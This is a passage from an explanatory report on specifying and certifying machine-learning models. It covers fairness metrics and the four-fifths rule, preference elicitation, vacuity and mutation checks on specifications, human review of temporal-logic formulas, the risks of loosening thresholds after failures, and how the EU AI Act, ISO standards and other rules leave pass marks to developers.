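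Both theorems take the base rates as given, but base rates can themselves be unfair. Courts learn about reoffending largely from arrests, so part of the gap between 51% and 39% may come from how the police treat each group. Applicants in Group B may default more often because banks charge them higher interest. Certifying the model against any of the three definitions would leave that higher interest in place.

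### Why four fifths is a weak threshold

Demographic parity also needs a threshold, and many developers use a ratio of 0.8. The number comes from American employment regulation. A panel that advised California's Fair Employment Practice Commission proposed it in the early 1970s, and federal agencies adopted it in 1978. If a group's hiring rate was below four fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regarded the gap as evidence of adverse impact. According to Dan Biddle's handbook *Adverse Impact and Test Validation*, 80% was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%.

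In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) criticise fairness researchers for turning this rule of thumb into a general metric, which popular software toolkits now include. In court, a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of discrimination. Judges give more weight to tests of statistical significance, the choice of comparison population can decide a case, and an employer can defend a gap by showing a business need. Watkins and colleagues say that only regulators with limited resources use the rule, and that they use it for employment cases that don't go to court.

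Some arithmetic shows why the ratio works badly as a pass mark:

- Hiring 3 of 10 applicants from one group and 5 of 10 from another gives a ratio of 0.6, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 applicants in each group, rates of 41% and 50% pass at 0.82, although chance can't explain the gap.
- A lender that approves 96% of one group and 90% of another passes at 0.94, yet it rejects people in the less successful group two and a half times as often.
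- A perfect loan model, which approved exactly the people who would repay, would score 0.4 in the example above and fail. A coin toss would score 1 and pass.

The rule is reasonable for deciding which employers to investigate, because investigators can then consider what the ratio leaves out. Certification usually has no second stage in which to do this.

Chouldechova's analysis suggests a threshold with a clearer meaning. Suppose a high-risk label leads to a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is then:

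(longer sentence − shorter sentence) × difference in the share with a high-risk label

If the label adds 12 months and the shares are 40% and 20%, innocuous members of the first group serve an average of 2.4 months more than those of the second.

### Guides that match definitions to circumstances

A survey like that of Seshia and colleagues lists definitions of fairness but leaves the choice to the reader. Decision guides take users through a series of questions to reach a definition. In the Fairness Tree, part of the auditing toolkit Aequitas that the University of Chicago released in 2018, users first choose between equal representation and equal errors. If they choose errors, they then state whether being selected by the model could harm or help people, because the error that matters most is wrongly selecting people for punishment in the first case and wrongly denying them help in the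 second. Boris Ruf and Marcin Detyniecki's *Fairness Compass* (2021) uses a similar tree.

Asking these questions rules out properties that don't suit the application. Chouldechova considers demographic parity suitable for hiring or university admissions, where a law or policy may call for proportional numbers from each group, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime. The choice also depends on the tool's purpose. American federal courts use one risk score to decide which offenders need support, so a high-risk label from that score may benefit the offender.

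A guide can't resolve a disagreement about how to describe the situation, though. A loan helps someone who repays it and harms someone who defaults. A user who thinks mainly of the help would equalise approval rates between groups for people who repay, and one who thinks mainly of the harm would equalise them for people who default. The guides also select a property without setting a threshold for it.

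### Inferring a trade-off from comparisons

Metric elicitation infers a person's preferred trade-off from choices between pairs of models. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, introduced it because people are often inaccurate when they have to score a model directly. Their leading example is a doctor who wants a model to detect cancer. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the doctor values a model by

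a × TN + (1 − a) × TP

where TP is the share of all patients who have cancer and whom the model flags, TN is the share who are healthy and whom it clears, and a is an unknown weight between 0 and 1. The best model for this doctor flags a patient whenever the estimated probability of cancer is at least a. Finding the weight is therefore the same as finding the cut-off whose results the doctor likes best. The search goes like this:

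1. Mark five evenly spaced cut-offs: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
2. Show the doctor the results for each neighbouring pair, which takes four comparisons, and ask which model is better.
3. Find the half of the range that contains the favourite. As the cut-off rises, the doctor's liking should climb to a single peak and then fall, so a doctor who prefers 0.25 to both 0 and 0.5 has a favourite somewhere between 0 and 0.5.
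4. Divide that half in the same way and repeat.

Narrowing the range to less than 0.05 takes five rounds, or 20 comparisons, and each further round halves the range. Hiranandani and colleagues proved that no method could make the number of comparisons grow more slowly. They also showed that the result stays close to the true weight if the doctor errs only on pairs of nearly equal value. But they tested the search only on simulated answers.

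Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, gave the task to ten people aged 25 to 28. When asked directly how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, none could answer with full confidence. The search still produced a weight for each person, and the weights predicted 73% to 100% of each person's choices in 15 further comparisons, though Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no simpler method to compare this with. The weights varied widely. For two people, a missed cancer was about 31 times as bad as a false alarm, and for another it was less than twice as bad.

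*Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020) extends the method to conflicts between accuracy and fairness, with a formula that in simplified form is:

total cost = (1 − λ) × cost of errors + λ × cost of differences between groups

The comparisons must now also reveal λ, the importance of fairness relative to accuracy. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) allows more complicated formulas, and *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) adds considerations that error counts leave out. A bank could use the elicited formula to choose among its feasible models, then use the chosen model's gaps between groups as the thresholds for certifying later versions.

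### Asking about results for everyone

A team at Carnegie Mellon University and the Medical University of South Carolina chose goals for allocating donor hearts by asking people to compare nationwide results (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*). The team objects to the usual question of which of two patients should get an organ, because it has people judge the mechanism instead of what it should achieve. In one comparison, option A adds 9.7 years of life per donor heart, with 2,324 deaths a year on the waiting list and 626 transplants a year for patients from disadvantaged communities. For option B, the figures are 10.4 years, 1,632 deaths and 572 transplants.

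The 26 participants needed about 40 comparisons each. The weights learned from their answers predicted 75.8% of their responses to ten further questions, or 80% excluding the pairs they called too close to judge. Language models that were also given some participants' written reasons did no better. Extra years of life had an average weight of 0.37, and transplants for disadvantaged communities had an average weight of 0.09. The average weight for patients whose biology makes a match hard to find was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so participants disagreed strongly about how much priority to give them.

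Like the basic form of metric elicitation, this method assumes a fixed rate of exchange between goals, so it can't represent the preferences of someone who accepts any gap of up to ten percentage points and refuses anything larger. Zilberstein and colleagues defend the assumption by proving that the information needed can grow exponentially with the number of goals without some restriction on people's preferences.

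### Do people give the same answer twice?

People answer hard moral questions less consistently than easy ones. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 participants, people went against their usual choice at most 1% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. On controversial pairs, they did so about 10–18% of the time across both studies, and more often when they found the decision difficult.

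This is a problem for metric elicitation, because the search narrows to pairs that the person finds almost equally good. The last few comparisons are therefore the least reliable, and a weight of 0.141 is more precise than the answers used to calculate it. Repeating the whole search on another day would show how much the weight changes.

Someone who changes an answer may be unsure or may have changed their mind, and a specification ought to respect a change of mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) showed participants the same six kidney cases twice in each session and again in later sessions, which can help to distinguish the two. Of these participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Someone who contradicts themselves within a session is probably unsure, while someone whose answers change only between sessions may have reconsidered. A bank could use the same design for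 questions about loans.

### Consulting the people affected

Groups that discuss fairness tend to want several definitions at once. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people without AI expertise chose definitions for a credit-rating model, first alone and then in three groups of six. No definition was the overall favourite, and the groups usually compromised by combining several. The 26 lay participants in *I think this is fair* (2025) chose different definitions for different attributes and tended to set strict thresholds, though the thresholds differed. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025), a study of job matching, sorted participants into five clusters with different preferences.

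A compromise may be impossible to meet if it sets strict limits on each of the conflicting properties. Suppose a group decides that the loan model's error rates may differ between Groups A and B by at most 5 percentage points, and that the share of approved applicants who repay may differ by at most 10 points. If the bank leaves its decisions for Group A as they are, the model can approve at most 85% of repayers in Group B and must approve at least 15% of non-repayers. At best, 17 of 29 approved applicants in Group B then repay, or 59%, which is 21 points below Group A and so exceeds the 10-point limit. Someone should do this calculation during the meeting so that the group, rather than the developer, decides which limit to relax.

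The wording of a question can also change what people accept. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the United States about automated decisions on mortgages, jobs, health insurance and prison sentences. The survey described bias as favouring one group, and some participants found this more acceptable than marginalising a group. When benefits are limited, both descriptions can apply to the same decisions. A consultation should therefore describe each option both in terms of whom it favours and in terms of whom it marginalises.

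Bosri and colleagues also found that how people balanced fairness against privacy depended on the type of decision, so a bank can't base its specification on a study of hiring. In three of the four settings, participants significantly preferred a human decision-maker to an automated one. Metric elicitation can't capture that preference because every comparison is between two models.

### Can a procedure make the choice?

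One view is that no procedure can choose between these properties, because each protects different people. Equal error rates protect reliable borrowers in Group B, and predictive parity ensures that approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both groups. We can learn from facts about the applicants how much people would lose under each option, but not whose interests should come first. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a way of resolving the conflict, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". On this view, elicitation may do harm by making a judgement look like a measurement. The average weights for donor hearts came from 26 members of academic communities, and a different 26 people might have given very different ones.

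People who favour a formal procedure agree that the choice depends on values, but argue that a bank without a procedure still makes that choice implicitly, because its model will have some ratio of approval rates and some gap in error rates between groups whether or not anyone chose them. A procedure can rule out impossible combinations of properties and reveal inconsistencies, such as a hospital treating a missed cancer as 31 times as bad as a false alarm in one department and twice as bad in another. It also gives people outside the organisation something specific to dispute.

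This reply is convincing if the procedure records who took part and where they disagreed, which an average hides. For the loan model, the record would show that the bank chose equal error rates knowing that this meant approving 32% of Group B and 50% of Group A, and who accepted that result and why. A rejected applicant could then challenge that reason.

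## How can a specification be checked before it is used?

A bank that has chosen equal error rates for its loan model still has to write that requirement down, and a verifier won't detect a bad requirement. A useless model may meet the requirement, or no model may be able to. The requirement may also miss known failures or allow behaviour that the people responsible never intended. Engineers can check for each of these faults before verification, mostly with tests from chip design and programming.

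### Would a useless model pass?

A classifier that labels every image "cat" satisfies every local robustness specification at any radius, because changing an image never changes its label. Trivial models can satisfy other properties too. A model with a constant output satisfies monotonicity, and a bank that approves every applicant achieves both equal error rates and demographic parity.

The easiest test is to try the specification on a few useless models, such as one that always gives the same output and one that answers at random. If any of them passes, the specification needs a further requirement, usually on accuracy. For example, the specification could cover 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and require the correct label throughout the permitted region around at least 600 of them. A model that labels every image "cat" would then fail, because it is correct for only 100.

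Chip designers met a related problem in the 1990s. A typical requirement for a chip is that a grant eventually follows every request:

always: request ⇒ eventually grant

Suppose a specification requires a chip to grant every request. A chip that never receives a request meets this requirement, even if its circuit for grants is broken. Engineers say that such a chip passes vacuously. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes an estimate by Beer and colleagues that about 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's environment.

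Verifiers can detect vacuous passes automatically. An engineer replaces one part of the formula with "true", then with "false", and verifies both versions. If the result is the same both times, that part has no effect. Replacing "grant" with "false" turns the requirement above into "no request ever occurs", and if the chip meets this too, it passed vacuously. *LASA* (2025), a method that uses language models to write security properties for chips, uses the same definition of a vacuous pass. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a check that doesn't need a system, because it looks for parts of the formula that are logically redundant. For example, if a car's speed must exceed 120 at some point, also requiring it to exceed 100 at some point adds nothing.

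Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, applied the idea to policies, programs that choose an agent's actions, which had learned by trial and error. In one task, an agent crosses a frozen lake without falling into a hole. If it steps on a certain square, it must later visit a reset square. Two routes of eight moves reach the goal. One uses both squares, and the other avoids the first square, so the reset rule never applies. Both meet the specification and earn the same reward. Bacchiani tells them apart by changing the formula so that a reset is impossible and checking whether the route still passes. A policy's vacuity score is then:

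1 − probability that the rule made a difference, given that the policy met the specification

The rewards used in training affected this score. When the only reward came at the end, for meeting the specification, the score was on average 0.24 higher than that of policies that performed equally well. When the agent also earned rewards for progress, the score was 0.17 lower. In a second task, every trained taxi avoided the situation that triggers a maintenance rule. A report of full compliance would be true, but an engineer could not learn from it what the taxi does when the maintenance warning comes on. Bacchiani recommends adding tests that force the trigger. The size of the training effect may not carry over to larger systems, because the tasks were small enough to calculate every probability exactly and training affected vacuity only in the frozen lake task.

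Such automatic checks exist for formulas about behaviour over time, but according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), there is no equivalent for the commands and test suites that usually check the work of AI agents.

### Could any model pass?

Requirements that are reasonable one by one can be impossible together. Suppose engineers write three rules for a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part from a wear sensor:

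- for readings from 0 to 10, the estimate is between 500 and 600 hours
- for readings from 20 to 30, the estimate is between 700 and 800 hours
- the estimate never rises as the reading rises

A solver can find the conflict without a network. Let a be the estimate at a reading of 5 and b the estimate at 25. The rules require a to be at most 600, b to be at least 700, and b to be no larger than a. No pair of numbers satisfies all three. The engineers probably swapped two figures or combined data from different parts. If they verified a trained network first, it would fail, and they might spend weeks retraining it.

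Researchers have already run some consistency checks on learned systems. Păsăreanu and colleagues began their analysis of the taxiing aircraft by confirming that the aircraft stays safe when every estimate is correct. If it had not, no perception network could have met the requirement. Yang and colleagues used the distance between classes to calculate a limit on the perturbation radius, which serves the same purpose for image classifiers.

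When a task involves chance, a specification can be checked against how often the best possible model would succeed. In one of Bacchiani's tasks, an agent must reach its goal without pressing a button that stops a supervisor from interrupting it. Even the best policy succeeds in only half of all runs, so no model could meet a specification that required a 60% success rate.

Failed training is poor evidence that a specification is impossible to meet. On a grid task with bombs and walls, Bacchiani tested three ways of rewarding the agent, with 28 attempts each, some with a million or more training episodes. Two never produced a policy that met the specification, while the third did so in every attempt. A team that had tried only the first two might well have loosened an achievable requirement.

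### Does it catch faulty models and known failures?

Programmers have used mutation testing since the 1970s to find out whether their tests are any good. They introduce a deliberate fault into a program, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, and run the tests. If every test still passes, the tests are too weak to detect that fault. The same can be done with a specification and a set of deliberately faulty models. Here are three faulty loan models and three requirements, where the robustness requirement covers only applicants well away from the cut-off:

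| Faulty model | Robust to 1% changes in income | Monotonic in income | Approves at least 80% of repayers and at most 20% of non-repayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Prefers lower incomes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Rejects everyone from one small district | Passes | Passes | Passes |

All three models meet the robustness requirement. The model that rejects every applicant from one district also meets every other requirement, because too few applicants live there to affect the error rates much. To detect this flaw, the bank would need to add a requirement that changing only an applicant's district does not change the decision.

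Good models must also satisfy the specification. Even a perfect network would often violate AutoSpec's specifications. SpecTRA's rules for video streaming are worse, because they reject every version of Pensieve but accept a player that never changes its bit rate.

Another check changes the specification instead of the model, by weakening one clause and retraining to see whether the behaviour changes. Bacchiani proves that this can mislead if some policy meets the full specification with certainty. That policy also meets the weakened version, so it is a perfect solution to both training tasks, and any difference between the two trained policies may be due to luck. Many clauses also can't be weakened usefully. Of 4,526 parts in 173 published specifications, only 631 passed a basic screen for whether weakening them would give a distinct and meaningful variant. Comparing opposite requirements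 worked much better. Bacchiani trained 50 policies to visit a square and 50 to avoid it, and the two groups behaved clearly differently.

A specification can also be checked against known failures. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* traces coverage measures back to simulation, where engineers used them to find states of a chip that their tests had never visited. It cites industrial cases in which coverage analysis revealed design errors that earlier verification had missed. For a learned model, a team could check which recorded failures violate the specification. Bak and Tran's collisions would suit this well, because each is a sequence of inputs and advice that an engineer could compare with the ten ACAS Xu properties. A collision that violates none of the ten would reveal a gap in the specification.

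Before writing the specification, the team should set aside some failures to test it on, as developers do with test data, because people can easily write rules that catch failures they have already seen. A small set of failures is still only weak evidence. If the specification catches nine of ten failures that its writers had not seen, the true share it catches could be as low as 61% at the 95% confidence level.

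For learned models, the loan table and the collision check are proposals based on an analogy with hardware and software. The analogy is imperfect because programmers know what typical mistakes look like and can plant realistic ones. But a network's faults come from its data and training, and the faulty models a team thinks of may not resemble the one it builds.

### Can people tell what a specification allows?

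Somebody also has to judge whether the specification matches what the people responsible want. Researchers often assume that this is easy when the specification is a logical formula. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic, the family of notations for behaviour over time. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

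Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 people, 13 of whom rated themselves familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 starting positions in a simple grid-based game of capture the flag, together with a specification for the blue team's movements. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home without coming too close to the red players, who never moved. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plan that met it could lose, or no plan could meet it. They saw the specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree.

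Participants correctly judged whether a specification was valid 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English text. Those familiar with formal methods did slightly better, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

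People also tended to accept specifications, and when one allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that many looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. A reviewer who did the same would approve a specification that permits an accident.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested whether working through examples would help. Each of their 55 participants judged ten specifications "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would average 50% correct. One group only gave answers. The other two groups first had to draw routes that met the specification, either three winning routes before answering "valid" or one losing route before answering "invalid". One of these two groups also had a program that rejected any route that broke the specification.

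| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification they were supposed to meet, which means many people had misunderstood it.

Both experiments used an artificial game, and few participants had much training. Siu and colleagues therefore decline to predict how well people would do with real robots. But the game also had a simple, exact goal, whereas an engineer may have to check a formula against an aim like "drive safely near cyclists".

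Specifications for neural networks can be even harder to read. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness requirement that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in the original VNN-LIB. The writer also has to negate the requirement by hand, because the verifier searches for violations. If the writer forgets, the verifier searches for inputs on which the network behaves correctly. Running the specification on a model with a known fault would expose this mistake quickly.

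People seem to do better when they judge one example at a time. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman and colleagues studied students and researchers who knew temporal logic. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that these participants were fairly good at judging whether a given behaviour met a formula. Hurley and colleagues suggest having a program pick out behaviours that only just meet the specification and show them to the reviewer. This could help where drawing routes did not, because people draw the routes they already have in mind. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates examples from a formula. Even with their background in logic, its makers found it useful for their own formulas about dangerous traffic situations. That is encouraging, but it is their own experience, not an experiment with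 reviewers.

### What if the model fails?

After a failed certification, the easiest remedy is to loosen the threshold. Suppose a classifier fails at a radius of 8/255, then at 6/255, and passes at 4/255. The certificate for 4/255 is true, but it no longer shows that the classifier is good enough. If 90% of adequate models and 10% of inadequate ones would pass at a fixed radius, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is adequate by nine. If the developer instead reduces the radius until the model passes, nearly every model eventually passes, and the pass itself leaves the odds almost unchanged. The developer could honestly publish 4/255 as a measurement of what the classifier tolerates, but presenting it as what the application needs would be misleading.

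Repeated attempts also make statistical evidence less reliable. Suppose a model whose failure rate is just at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the developer may repeat the test on fresh samples until the model passes, its chance of passing within ten attempts is about 40%. A mathematical proof doesn't have this problem, because its validity doesn't depend on how many attempts came before it.

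Some revisions are justified all the same, because a failure can reveal a real mistake in the specification. The reason for the change has to come from facts about the task or the surroundings:

| What the team finds after the failure | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The counterexample is a 3 that people now read as a 5 | Reduce the radius, because the specification demanded a wrong answer |
| New measurements show that the sensor errs by at most 0.1, not 0.3 | Reduce the radius to 0.1 |
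| The failures occur only in fog | Exclude fog, but only if the product switches itself off in fog |
| Retraining would delay the launch | Keep the specification and repair or reject the model |

Revisions to a specification can make it too lax overall, even when each one is justified. Teams look hard for mistakes in a specification when their model has failed but seldom when it has passed, so they find the mistakes that make the specification too strict and miss those that make it too lax. Checking the specification thoroughly before the first verification reduces this bias, because nobody yet knows which mistakes would help the model.

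### Fixing the rules in advance

A team can also commit to a specification before it sees the result by recording it, the reason for each number and the kinds of evidence that would justify a change. Someone other than the developer would have to approve any loosening, and the certificate would list every failed attempt and revision. After a change, the team would repeat the tests with useless and faulty models and use fresh data for any statistical claim.

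RBC Borealis recommends verifying a model after training but before the final evaluation on test data, so that developers can still change the model without biasing that evaluation. It does not give a procedure for deciding what to change.

The best evidence for committing in advance comes from medicine, where researchers could once choose which outcome to emphasise after seeing their data. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, two did. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Advance commitment remains a proposal for certifying machine learning models. Researchers could measure its effect by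 comparing how often teams loosen their thresholds with and without it.

During development, a team can revise the specification as often as it likes, using trial models and counterexamples to learn what the specification should require. It then fixes the specification before verifying the model it intends to release. If the team finds a new hazard in that model, it can tighten the specification at once, since a stricter requirement cannot make the model easier to certify.

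## Do laws and technical standards say what to certify against?

A team that wants to fix its specification in advance might hope to copy it from a law or a technical standard. Most of these name the properties that matter and leave the input range and the threshold to the developer:

| Instrument | Property | Input range | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Accuracy and robustness, by a metric that the developer picks | Developer | Developer |
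| ISO/IEC 24029-2, on proofs of robustness | Several kinds of robustness to choose from | Developer | Developer |
| Aviation safety rules | Developer, from the hazards | Developer, subject to the regulator's approval | Fixed for the aircraft, not for the model |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | Developer, from the hazards | Developer | Developer |
| FMVSS 127, a US rule on automatic braking | Fixed for the car | Fixed test conditions | Fixed for the car |
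| New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring tools | Fixed | Mostly fixed | None |
| CertAInty, a Swiss certification scheme | Developer, with a list of metrics to choose from | Developer | Developer |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. These include software that assesses credit, screens job applicants or serves as a safety component in a lift. Article 9 requires developers to test such a system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined in advance and that suit its purpose. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and developers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use.

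Under these rules, a bank with a loan model chooses the metric and the pass mark. It also assesses the model itself, because the Act does not require an outside assessor for credit scoring. The Act requires developers to examine their data for bias, but it doesn't specify whether a model should satisfy equal error rates, predictive parity or demographic parity.

Article 9 requires the threshold to be chosen before testing. A bank that tested its model, found that it approved 76% of reliable borrowers and then declared 75% an appropriate threshold would break the rule. An outsider could prove the breach only from dated records.

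Harmonised standards should supply the missing detail. European standards bodies write them at the request of the European Commission. If a developer follows one, authorities presume that the system meets the matching legal requirement (a "presumption of conformity"). In *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023) called the draft Act's requirements very abstract and looked to these standards for clear specifications that auditors could check.

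The harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 from two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in October 2026. It covers quality management, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that following it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which covers the same subject. A company could therefore follow EN 18286 in full and still have no figure for how accurate its model must be.

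Standards for accuracy and robustness are much further behind, although the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists both among the requested subjects. An earlier draft covered the two together. Its scope, reprinted by Serbia's standards institute in ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), included "high-level horizontal requirements", meaning requirements for every sector, and a method for fitting them to each application. By July 2026, the list of major drafts in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, no longer included a part on accuracy or robustness. The German standards institute then recorded two new projects, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* part for robustness and its companion part for accuracy, both with a start date of 4 August 2026. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the accuracy part is again "not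 specific to any particular sector", so it is unlikely to set a pass mark for particular applications such as toys or credit scoring.

In 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates will apply even if the standards haven't been published. The two new projects have less than 16 months from their start to the first date, while the quality management standard took more than three years from the Commission's request. In the meantime, developers can use guides such as the legally non-binding one on robustness from Spain's AI agency, AESIA.

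To save time, CEN and CENELEC can now skip the final vote on a draft that gets a positive result in the public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that comments from the enquiry will then wait for the next version. A weak requirement could therefore take effect even if someone correctly objected to it during the enquiry. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November 2026 for more openness about how the standards are developed.

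### Standards for proofs, aircraft and cars

The 2023 international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 comes closest to addressing formal certification. It explains how to select and apply formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust. The properties it describes include stability, which requires the output to stay the same over a region of inputs, and reachability, which concerns a network's behaviour over several steps in its environment. The developer has to choose the region for stability, so a team could apply the method correctly by proving stability at a radius of 0.01/255, even if its camera's noise were a thousand times larger. ISO/IEC has also drafted a third part of the series, on statistical methods.

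In aviation, a failure that could destroy a large passenger aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing can't demonstrate this, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. For software, regulators therefore rely mainly on evidence that the developer followed a strict process, which becomes stricter as the possible harm increases.

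The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has applied this approach to machine learning. Under its 2024 guidance, applicants define the operational design domain and the performance metrics, and state in numbers how far performance may drop on new inputs. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has been working on a process standard called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Neither EASA nor the committee gives a maximum error rate for, say, a network that finds runways. The applicant has to derive one from the aircraft's limit and justify it to the regulator, who can reject it, whereas a bank that assesses its own loan model has no such reviewer.

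For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) describes how to derive safety requirements for an AI component from those of the vehicle, much as AMLAS does, but leaves the manufacturer to set the numerical targets. ISO 26262, the older standard for vehicle electronics, does set a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours for the most critical functions. That target doesn't cover a network mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow, because this can happen when the hardware is working perfectly.

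The US road safety regulator took a different approach in FMVSS 127, a rule on automatic emergency brakes. As adopted in 2024, it requires new cars to stop without touching a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour, and to brake for pedestrians at up to 45 miles per hour, by day and by night. Manufacturers can't choose an easier target, and the same test applies whether or not the brake uses a neural network. But the pedestrian tests use dummies in set positions, and a network could recognise every dummy and still miss a person in a wheelchair. The manufacturer therefore still needs a specification for what the network must recognise outside the tests.

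### What an auditor checks

American lawmakers have also taken up independent audits of AI developers, including in Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. Auditors need a standard to check developers against, but neither California bill sets a threshold that a model has to meet. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would let the state approve private organisations to certify developers against the organisations' own standards. Certified developers would gain a defence in lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and rules on their independence.

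If private certifiers write the standards and developers can choose their certifier, the one with the lowest threshold may attract the most customers. The state could prevent this by rejecting weak standards, but its officials would then have to decide for themselves what is strong enough. The alternative is to audit developers against their own published safety frameworks. This catches broken promises, but a developer that promised little would pass easily.

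New York City's Local Law 144 specifies a metric but sets no minimum score. Employers who use automated tools to select candidates must have an independent auditor calculate an impact ratio, the same ratio of selection rates that the four-fifths rule uses. The auditor normally uses records of real applicants, and the employer must publish the results. A tool with a ratio of 0.3 can therefore stay in use after the audit, although the employer may still lose a discrimination case.

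Publishing comparable figures could put pressure on employers even without a pass mark, but few have published any. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and those with poor ratios have a reason to decide that it doesn't. Because of this discretion, the study could not determine how many of the other employers had broken the law.

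### From a requirement to a number in CertAInty

Certification schemes try to turn legal requirements into tests that someone can run. CertAInty, which Zurich University of Applied Sciences developed with the certification company CertX, draws on 38 laws, standards and guides. *AI Assessment in Practice* (Forster, Schilling and colleagues) explains that these documents don't make clear which methods and metrics to use. The scheme, which doesn't yet cover fairness, turns them into 139 objectives and 260 "means of compliance", which are documents, processes or technical tests that show whether a system meets an objective.

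Billeter, Brunner and colleagues, in *A Certification Scheme for Artificial Intelligence based Systems*, apply the scheme to a network that detects seven types of vehicle on construction sites:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Legal aim | A reliable system |
| Objectives | The applicant defines performance metrics, and target ranges for the operating conditions |
| Property | Several metrics, including precision (the share of detections that are right) and recall (the share of vehicles detected) |
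| Input range | Changes such as noise, blur, rotation by up to 10 degrees, and five levels each of snow, fog, rain, sand and dust |
| Threshold | Precision above 90%, averaged over the seven types, with no target yet for disturbed images |

The first four steps improve on "appropriate" because each disturbance refers to a documented operating condition, such as the type of camera or snowfall, and another team could repeat the tests. But Billeter and colleagues say they set the 90% figure arbitrarily, because they wanted to demonstrate the assessment rather than build the best detector. The printed objectives require a justification for the choice of metrics but not for the expected level of performance.

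The results show why the number also needs to be justified. The network's precision passed 90% on the images used to decide when to stop training, but averaged only 87% on the test images. Precision also ignores vehicles that the network misses. It missed 41% of mobile cranes and 38% of dump trucks, so a network could reach the target and still be useless for warning workers. A hazard analysis would probably have led to a target for recall.

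Billeter and colleagues then tested the network on disturbed images, found that its performance dropped significantly, and said the next step was to define target ranges "based on the results". This is acceptable in a demonstration. A developer who did the same with a finished product would be setting the passing threshold after seeing the test results, which Article 9 forbids.

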